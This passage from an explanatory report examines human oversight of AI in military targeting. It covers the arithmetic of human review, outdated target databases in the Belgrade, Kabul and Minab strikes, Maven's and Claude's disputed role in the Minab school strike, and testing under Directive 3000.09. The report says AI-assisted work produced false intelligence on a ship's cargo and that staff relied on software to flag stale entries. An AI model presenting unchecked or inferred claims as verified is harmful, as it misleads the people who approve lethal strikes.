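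The participants judged recorded moves and could not question the AI. In a live exchange, they might have caught more errors by asking it to describe its choice, or they might have grown tired of asking. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence about what a message should contain than about how often a drone crew would make such mistakes.

### Whether human review removes more errors than it adds

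Human reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes, but they also accept wrong advice and overrule correct advice. The experiments above contain examples of both outcomes, so it is useful to ask when human review does more good than harm.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* notes that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks, the kind that matter for identifying targets. It also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which doctors and AI almost never combined their strengths fully. The results depended heavily on how they worked together and how expert the doctors were.

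Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI alone and to lose when the AI was better. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns a tenth of its correct answers. The accuracy after review is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%

so the review has made the results worse. If the software is right only 60% of the time, the same reviewer raises accuracy to

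0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%

As software becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn by mistake. At 90% accuracy, review helps only if the share of errors reviewers catch is more than nine times the share of correct answers they overturn. The eight-person votes in the drone study far exceeded that ratio, catching 43% of the wrong cues and overturning 1% of the right ones, but few tactical teams can assign eight people to each vehicle.

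This supports reviewing selected cases instead of everything, provided the software can identify the doubtful ones, which it could not do in the puzzle study. According to *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, people are also poor at judging which decisions to give a machine. Explanations tend to make people accept more advice without making the team perform better than its stronger member would alone. Explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make the advice easy to check. The puzzle descriptions did so, as does a display that shows the drone's picture beside the features that led to the label.

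A reviewer with separate information can add more than these averages suggest. In many of the experiments, the person and the AI judged the same picture or record, so the person had little to add when the AI was more accurate. A drone operator, by contrast, may know from the radio that a friendly convoy is on the road. Better image recognition would not give the software that fact, which could justify overruling an identification made with even a well-calibrated 99% confidence.

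Accuracy also counts every error equally, which a commander should not do. If the software recommended 100 vehicles for a strike and 90 were launchers, the reviewer described above would spare 5 of the 10 harmless vehicles but let 9 launchers go, raising total errors from 10 to 14. The review is still worthwhile if striking a harmless vehicle is at least 1.8 times as bad as letting a launcher escape.

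## Outdated and missing information in targeting and planning, 1999 to 2026

A reviewer with separate information can catch errors that recognition software misses. In planned strikes on buildings, however, that information often comes from a database and may be years old. The officers who approve such a strike may never see the building live, and they rely on a stored record of its location and who uses it.

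### Why an old record looks certain

A crew can roughly estimate the random error in live readings from how much repeated readings vary. A database entry, by contrast, shows the same coordinates and label every time someone opens it, even if the entry is wrong.

A plain database entry also has nothing like the Kalman filter's variance, which increases between readings. Suppose that 2% of the buildings in a country change use each year. After *t* years, the chance that a building is no longer what its label describes is

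1 − 0.98^t

This gives 2% after one year, 13% after seven and 33% after twenty, but the entry looks the same throughout. The coordinates may also stay correct to the metre while the label goes out of date, in which case even a more accurate missile would hit the wrong kind of building.

Missing records cause a similar problem. If a planner searches for schools within 500 metres of a target and finds none, the planner cannot tell from the result whether there are no schools or nobody entered them.

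### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, gave Congress the official explanation in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). He said that intelligence officers knew the arms agency's street address, but the armed forces needed coordinates. None of the three maps the officers consulted marked the headquarters. An officer therefore estimated its position with a land navigation method that gives only approximate locations, and picked out the embassy by mistake.

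The CIA then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. All the databases still placed the Chinese embassy at its old site, about four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, and US officials had visited the new building several times. A 1997 intelligence report on another subject gave the correct address, but nobody copied it into the databases. Tenet explained that the databases catalogued targets, so diplomatic buildings got little attention.

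At three CIA meetings to review the proposal, no one asked how the officer had found the location. The target package contained no warning that the position was approximate, so military reviewers assumed it was accurate. They checked the coordinates only against what a mapping analyst had already entered in the database. Tenet called this process circular. The two sets of coordinates would have matched even if the location was wrong.

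One intelligence officer doubted the target. He had learned of the proposal by chance and remembered that the arms agency was a block away. Three days before the attack, he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. He then found information that supported his view but left for a training course before passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way. He raised his concern again, but the officers in Naples understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target. The New York Times reported in 1999 that the CIA's inspector general also found that his concerns had gone unheeded. The official explanation did little to satisfy Chinese officials, many of whom suspected a deliberate attack.

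After the bombing, intelligence agencies set up faster procedures for critical database updates. They also agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved and, in future conflicts, to ask other governments where their buildings were. The embassy measures did not cover schools or clinics, which move and open far more often. Tenet said it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world, and that maintaining them was low-priority work that agencies cut first when resources were tight.

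### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

Up-to-date imagery does not prevent targeting errors if the people watching it start from a wrong assumption. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because intelligence reports linked such a car to a planned attack. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

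Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war, but blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit an existing belief. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though clear to someone looking for one.

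White Corollas are common in Kabul, so the car's match with the intelligence was weak evidence. The team also did not know who Ahmadi was, and no camera could have shown this. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. A person assigned to argue that the target is harmless can help, but only with access to information that the rest of the team lacks or has not considered.

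### How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary US military investigation found that the United States had fired the missile, a Tomahawk, and that officers had set its coordinates using outdated data.

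Counts of the dead in the Minab strike range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. A United Nations mission also counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities first reported 168 deaths, then lowered the figure to 156 in April after detailed investigations. Their revised total includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Iranian state media have reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because its researchers checked names across many sources.

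The site changed from a base to a school years before the strike. The dates in the following table come from satellite images that The New York Times examined and from investigations by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarise those investigations. Erfan's article appeared in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration.

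| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is inside the naval compound | Military site |
| By 2016 or 2017 | A barrier and separate entrances divide the building from the base | Military site |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from space | Military site |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool, but the target database still lists a military site |
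| 2019 to 2026 | The school remains in use | Reviewers check the building several times without correcting the entry |
| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school | Military site |

The 2019 note did not reach commanders because the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

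Imagery for the Minab target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the painted playground were there by then. If the reported age is right, the imagery's age was only part of the problem, because even the old images could have raised doubts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers a possible explanation. Reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to question a building listed as military in their records.

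Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target despite the analyst's concerns, and asked what formal procedure exists for reporting them. Revalidation can make an entry look better supported than it is, because reviewers who all consult the same old file add no new evidence. The officers on the Vincennes who repeated one F-14 report added none either.

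The intelligence agencies had also given the site little attention. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the military label, had focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, while Iran's navy had historically been a lower priority. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators did not know why nobody had done so.

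### Warnings and the pace of the first day

The target system contained warnings that some of its information was out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings called for officers to reverify the old intelligence, and that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. Harici, a Turkish news site, describes the warnings as automatic.

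These accounts all go back to the same anonymous sources at CNN, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also omit the number of targets that carried a warning, which is needed to judge how serious it was to ignore the warnings. If 20 targets out of 1,000 had one, ignoring it meant ignoring a specific sign of trouble. If 600 had one, commanders could not have used the warning to identify which entries to worry about, and stopping to deal with all of them would have delayed most of the attack.

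*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Erfan writes that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts and that Maven, which Palantir built, condensed hours of work into minutes.

Lack of time on the day is only part of the explanation. If a basic check of one building, with a recent image and a search of public records, took half an hour, checking 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. That is a modest effort for a large military headquarters, particularly when staff could do much of the work in advance. Albergotti's sources describe the Minab compound as a "deliberate target", one that planners select ahead of time, and think it was probably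 on a list that US forces had compiled over decades.

Few people had the specific job of looking for civilians. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian protection staff by about 90%. The team at US Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per building, one person working eight hours a day would need 63 days to check the first day's targets. No civilian protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

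### The dispute over Maven's role

In March, officials blamed old data and what they considered a common human error, and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also thought an intelligence error was probably the cause. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because even a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

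Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one contributing failure, along with outdated intelligence and the cuts in civilian protection. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, is a much stronger claim. O'Connor also lists over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

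Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Users could still have relied on the software too much, because software can process a wrong entry as designed while its users assume it has checked the entry. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on the site. If so, they were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider part of the software's function, and perhaps nobody was doing it. The same kind of interaction uncertainty contributed to the F/A-18 loss in 2003, when an officer misunderstood what Patriot would do next.

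It is less clear whether Maven itself proposed the school as a target. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

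These accounts may describe different steps. An analyst could have labelled the building years ago, and Maven could then have retrieved the entry, ranked it against other targets and suggested a weapon. In that case, the error would have come from the database, and Maven's recommendation would have placed the building prominently on the target list. Maven's image recognition errors in snow and jungle would have had little to do with the mistake. CSIS notes that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels Maven's AI gives to objects in images, but that is a different task from questioning an old label written by a person.

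The reports of warnings also appear to conflict with the report that Maven raised no flag. The warnings may have appeared in another program and never reached Maven's users, or senior officers may have dismissed them before other staff saw the target. In the first case, engineers need to connect the two systems. In the second, connecting them would change little, and the armed forces need a rule about who may dismiss a warning and on what evidence.

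The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November 2026. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April and that the command had held it since. A US official said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, yet the administration still had not directly accepted blame. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it leaves open what the person knew and how much checking they thought the software had done.

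### Intelligence and plans written with AI

AI can also create a false record instead of passing on an old one. In September 2026, CNN reported that false intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo had been prepared with the help of AI. How the AI contributed is unclear. It might have translated or summarised a document wrongly, drawn a false conclusion from the ship's movements, or accurately repeated a false source.

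Each possibility calls for a different check. A reader can catch a bad summary by opening the original document, but not a false claim in the document itself. If the cargo was only inferred, the report should have given a probability and listed the evidence. These details are easily lost when someone copies a conclusion into another system. "The ship may be carrying weapons" can become a field marked "cargo: weapons", which looks the same as an entry based on a physical inspection.

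Plans can contain errors even when the records behind them are correct. In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second round, seven companies and an Air Force team built software that proposed responses to events in a simulated battle, and the organisers compared its output with that of military crews. The Air Force reported that the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

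That is about 300 options per problem. The Air Force put the software's error rate on a par with that of people, but checking the software's output could still take more work. If one option in twenty is faulty, a set of 300 contains 15 faulty options, and a crew that spends 20 seconds on each option needs 100 minutes to check the whole set. The crew would lose most of the time the software had saved. To avoid that, it would have to let the software rank the options and check only the top few, which is reasonable only if the ranking puts faulty plans near the bottom.

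Some of the faults were also hard to spot, such as those in the plans from this work that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Such a plan may have the right aircraft, distances and timing, and fail only because a sensor does not work in the forecast conditions. A tired reviewer could easily approve it. Software can check for this kind of fault with a fixed rule that compares each sensor's limits with the forecast, provided the forecast is current and somebody has thought to write the rule.

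In the third round, also in 2025, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's. People took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against people in general. Even so, the large gap suggests that the faults of the earlier round were not inherent to the technology.

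High scores in such trials do not protect against a case like Minab, because assessors judge a plan by the facts of the scenario. If the scenario describes a building as a naval headquarters, they will count a plan to strike it with a suitable missile as valid. A useful further test would be to plant outdated entries in the scenario's database and count how many the software, the crew, and the two together find before approving a strike.

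### Dating every record

The easiest remedy is to show the age of every record. Each target entry needs two dates, the date someone last edited it and the date of the newest observation behind it. If a reviewer revalidated the Minab entry in 2025 from an image taken in 2019, a screen that displayed only the edit date would have made six-year-old information look current.

Age limits should also depend on what the record describes. A runway rarely becomes something else within five years, while a rented office may change hands every year. Planners could estimate how often entries become outdated by checking a random sample of old ones against new images. If 26 of 200 seven-year-old entries were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 13%. Commanders could then expect about 130 wrong labels in a list of 1,000 similar targets, though not all of these would be schools or other civilian sites.

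The reported bypassing of warnings shows that dates alone are not enough. A commander can see from the date that a record may be wrong, but someone still has to check it. Dates work better with a default that removes an overdue target from the strike list until a named officer confirms it with a new observation, so that a building is not struck if nobody checks.

### Linking databases

Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have been the most direct remedy in Minab, because the correct information already existed. Correct information about the embassy in Belgrade also existed, in a 1997 report. In both cases, one part of the government had information that the officers choosing targets did not.

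Linked systems also have to match each note to the right entry, which is the data association problem that radar engineers face with tracks. A phrase like "the north building" or a small error in coordinates could link a note to the wrong half of a compound. When a match is doubtful, the software should show the note beside both entries and let an analyst decide.

Linked databases can spread errors as easily as corrections. If three databases copy a wrong label from a fourth, a planner who consults all four will find that they agree. Each entry therefore needs to record its date and its origin, such as a particular satellite image or a visit by a diplomat. Software can then count four entries based on one observation as a single piece of evidence, and find every copy when someone corrects the original.

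### Automatic cross-checks

Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person, according to The Decoder. If 10 of 1,000 targets had become civilian sites, a check that detected 80% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 58 targets, 8 of them correctly.

Only 14% of the flags are correct, a rate that would be dangerous if each flag triggered a strike. Here, a false flag only leads to a review that takes an analyst half an hour. Reviewing all 58 flags takes 29 hours, which four people can do in one shift, while reviewing every target would take 500 hours. Engineers can therefore set a lenient threshold for a check meant to prevent strikes and accept many false alarms.

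The 942 targets without a flag would still include two civilian sites. Public maps are incomplete, and even some maps that the Yugoslav government produced after 1996 did not show the embassy's new location in Belgrade. An enemy could also add a false school to a public map to protect a base. A flag should therefore lead to a new review of the building instead of automatic removal, and the absence of a flag should not count as proof that a target is military.

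Palantir has already changed Maven in this direction. Erfan quotes the company as saying that new functions re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag errors that human reviewers missed. This could be valuable, but Palantir's description doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates. Without them, staff might again expect more of the software than it can do. The experiments on automation bias suggest that staff would also check less carefully themselves once they knew Maven was checking.

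### Compulsory review

US targeting rules include target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it for the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Making vetting compulsory would close that gap, but the number of reviews matters less than what the reviewers look at. The Belgrade target passed three CIA meetings and further military checks, and the Minab building passed several reviews over the years. A compulsory review should therefore require at least one source not used to create the record, which for a building usually means a recent image. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told Turse that an image and an agency's assurance are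 only the start of the work.

The main objection to vetting targets is that it causes delay, which can mean missing a mobile launcher. Postponing a strike on a building by a day generally does less harm because the building cannot move, although ships, weapons or commanders there may leave once the war has begun. A commander could therefore vet every fixed target before a campaign and keep the fast procedure for targets that appear during it.

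Reviews after a strike can find errors that all the earlier checks missed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the result afterwards than whether a person or a machine made the decision. After Minab, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week. Cohen's sources said nobody ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, although a US official said the separate investigation replaced it.

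The sources also said that, while strikes continued, Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers. An urgent search for other targets with old imagery or unlinked notes could have begun before anyone decided who was to blame, and it might have removed other civilian buildings from the target list before US forces struck them.

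## How the sources combine, and what testing can show

The old record on the Minab school did so much harm partly because its reviewers had little else to consult. One source of uncertainty often weakens the check that should catch errors from another. The launcher search, an invented example with invented figures, lets us calculate how much this can matter.

### From a noisy sensor to an overworked operator

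The noisier launcher software sends the operator about 8 real launchers and 224 false alarms. Suppose the operator examines each flagged vehicle with a separate camera, rejects 80% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the launchers. About 7 launchers and 45 false alarms remain, so 13% of the remaining alarms are real.

These checks take almost four hours at one minute per vehicle. If the crew has only two hours and accepts the other half of the alarms unchecked, about 7 launchers and 135 other vehicles remain, so only 5% of the remaining vehicles are launchers. Halving the noise would reduce the alarms to about 75, which the operator could check in an hour and a quarter.

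| Sensor noise | Alarms the operator checks | Launchers kept (of 10) | Other vehicles kept (of 990) | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All | 8.4 | 13 | 39% |
| Low | Half | 8.9 | 40 | 18% |
| High | All | 7.0 | 45 | 13% |
| High | Half | 7.3 | 135 | 5% |

The extra noise alone divides the odds that a remaining vehicle is a launcher by about 4. Skipping half the checks divides them by about 3, and the two together divide them by about 12. In this example, the noise causes both reductions, because the extra alarms use up the operator's time. If the crew ignored the unchecked alarms instead of accepting them, 13% of the remaining vehicles would still be launchers, but the crew would find only 3 or 4 launchers.

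### When a check shares the error

The 13% figure assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Suppose the operator has no separate camera and looks at the same blurred image as the software. A test on randomly chosen vehicles might still show that the operator rejects 80% of harmless ones and mistakes the other 198 of the 990 for launchers. But if the blur causes both to make the same mistakes, all 198 could be among the 224 that the software already flagged. The operator would then reject only 26 false alarms, and about 3% of the remaining alarms would be real, the same as before the check.

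A person and a machine that use the same evidence are likely to make some of the same mistakes, though complete overlap is an extreme case. If fog hides the features that distinguish a tanker from a launcher, neither the software nor the operator can see them. An officer who reviews a target using the same outdated record as the software reads the same wrong label. Two sensors on one drone have a similar weakness when they share its navigation error. To find out how much a human check helps, testers therefore need to measure how often operators catch the software's actual mistakes.

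Agreement between people can mislead for the same reason. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos does not show that the first report influenced the others, but soldiers who have just heard that an enemy is approaching are probably more likely to mistake someone else for the enemy.

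### When both decision loops work as designed

A team can fail even when the person and the software each meet their specifications. Suppose the software may reorder its list of likely launchers every 10 seconds, and the operator has 30 seconds to judge the top entry and press "confirm". If each update has a 10% chance of putting a different vehicle at the top, the chance of at least one change before the operator presses the button is

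1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The confirmation may then go to a vehicle the operator has not examined. Testing the software and the operator separately would reveal no fault, because the software updates on time and the operator answers on time.

The confirmation can cause a second error if the software treats it as new evidence. If the operator simply copied the software's flag, the probability of a launcher should stay at 3%. But the software may raise it to 13%, as it would after an independent check, and the next officer may take the higher figure as a reason to approve a strike.

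In their December 2025 analysis, Larwood and colleagues set out a way to look for such failures while a system is still on the drawing board. Applied to the launcher crew, it has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the operator and the software in separate columns, including how each observes, interprets, decides and acts.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses between the columns, such as the software's recommendation or the operator's confirmation.
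3. Ask a standard set of questions about each crossing to identify general types of failure.
4. Restate each failure in terms of this team. "Unstable output" becomes "the top vehicle changes while the operator is judging it".
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of questions. The first is about whether people will use the output as its designers intended. The second covers the machine's behaviour, including whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always produces the same output, and how much a small change in the input matters. It also covers how the machine handles uncertain inputs and whether its performance declines gradually near the limits of its intended conditions.

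In the launcher search, the fifth step would be to trace the changing list back to its cause, sensor noise, and forward to its result, a strike on an unexamined vehicle. Engineers could link each confirmation to a specific vehicle rather than a position in the list, and freeze the entry while the operator looks at it. The frozen information would age, so the screen should also show how old it is.

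The method depends on analysts asking the right questions, and it does not estimate how often each failure will happen. Larwood and colleagues' air traffic control example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The example shows how to use the method, but only a trial on real systems could show how many failures it finds.

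### What 300 successful trials establish

Trials can estimate how often a team fails. Suppose it completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a system's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

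Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. Patriot's two mistaken engagements in 2003 amounted to about 1 in 20,000 coalition flights. A system with that error rate would get through a 300-flight test without a mistake more than 98% of the time. Testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake to show that a system's error rate was below 1 in 20,000.

The 1% limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in snow, the snow results show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 10%. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, five viewing angles and five enemy countermeasures make 300 combinations. With one trial of each, a success in one combination is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% for that combination. Engineers can narrow the range using results from similar conditions, for example by testing in light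 and heavy fog to estimate performance in moderate fog, but this works only if performance changes smoothly between the two.

The trials must also be independent. Flying over the same ten parked lorries 30 times does not provide 300 separate tests of whether the software can recognise lorries.

Average failure rates are even less useful against an opponent. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the software fail half the time, but appears in only 1% of trials. The average failure rate could be close to 0.5%. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put that netting on every launcher, which would raise the rate to 50%.

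### Testing the team as well as the machine

Even thousands of trials of the software alone would not show how well the launcher crew performs with it. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing prepared for the Pentagon's operational test office, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that testers cannot predict a team's performance from what they know about its individual members. They propose measuring capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the members bring, such as training, sensors and knowledge of the mission. Interaction is how they share information and work during the mission, and performance is the result.

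Wojton and colleagues note that the machine may perform poorly even when the team completes its mission. They illustrate the problem with a drone that looks for survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which brings them to a human medic. A count of the people treated would not show whether the drone searched in a sensible order or whether the medic could keep up. If the medic compensated for the drone's mistakes in an easy test, the team might fail once there were more survivors.

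A useful test of the launcher crew would compare the software alone, operators alone and the two together on the same vehicles. Besides outdated database entries, testers could plant wrong labels and frozen radar readings, and record whether the operator noticed each error and what evidence revealed it.

Such results would still be uncertain. If operators rejected 40 of 50 false alarms, the 95% range for their true rejection rate would be about 67% to 89%, assuming independent trials. In the noisier launcher search, between 9% and 22% of the remaining alarms might then be real. Operators may also be more alert during the test than in service, because they expect errors to be planted and encounter errors more often.

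The US Department of Defense already requires tests with people. *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for actual operators to run through complete scenarios in a controlled environment during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes testing of human-machine teaming, calibrated trust and emergent behaviour as critical. Emergent behaviour arises when parts interact and may not appear when testers examine each part separately. But the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that its measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

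### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its definition of failure includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

The directive requires realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A weapon must also keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

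Operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. An officer misunderstood this division of tasks before the second Patriot loss.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Before a reviewed weapon enters service, its developers must have a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, and must show that they can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. A retrained network still needs testing, because it may make mistakes that the earlier version did not.

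Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain operator-supervised defences against sudden or mass attack, which probably include systems like Patriot. These exempt weapons must still meet their testing requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets notification requirements for waivers.

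The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The directive itself sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revised version by early December. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods within 120 days. It distinguishes reliability from robustness, which includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. The 300 trials measure reliability but give little evidence of robustness unless they include unfamiliar conditions.

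In June, a Senate committee approved draft legislation that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require ways for operators to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses.

### Whether this testing is enough

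The best case for relying on these requirements is that they combine realistic trials, trained operators, limits on use, monitoring and new tests after changes, instead of ending with one successful test. Commanders also have to compare an imperfect weapon with the alternatives, including human crews who make mistakes. Delay carries risks too, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth arguing that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

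Testing can support this case when a system has a narrow job in stable conditions. Three hundred varied trials of a system that spots ships on open water cover more of what it will encounter than 300 trials of one that identifies fighters in a city. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude, but thinks close ground combat requires human judgement that AI cannot replace. But his own mistake involved human judgement, and both Patriot losses happened in the air. So the amount of clutter is only one guide to how far a test result will apply.

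One argument against relying on testing is that some failures are too rare or unfamiliar to appear in a trial. Another is that a requirement is hard to test when its meaning is unsettled. The directive requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. US officials described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

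Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones to attack a group of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 10 metres a second, a tank could have travelled 12 km in those 20 minutes. It is unclear whether the commander's approval lets the drones search for individual tanks that might have belonged to the group. A test can show whether the drones recognise tanks, but people must first decide whether attacking these tanks would still carry out the commander's choice.

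The directive may also leave out important parts of the team, such as separate software that recommends targets, because it does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that policy should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The databases and recommendations behind a strike would then come under the same scrutiny as the missile.

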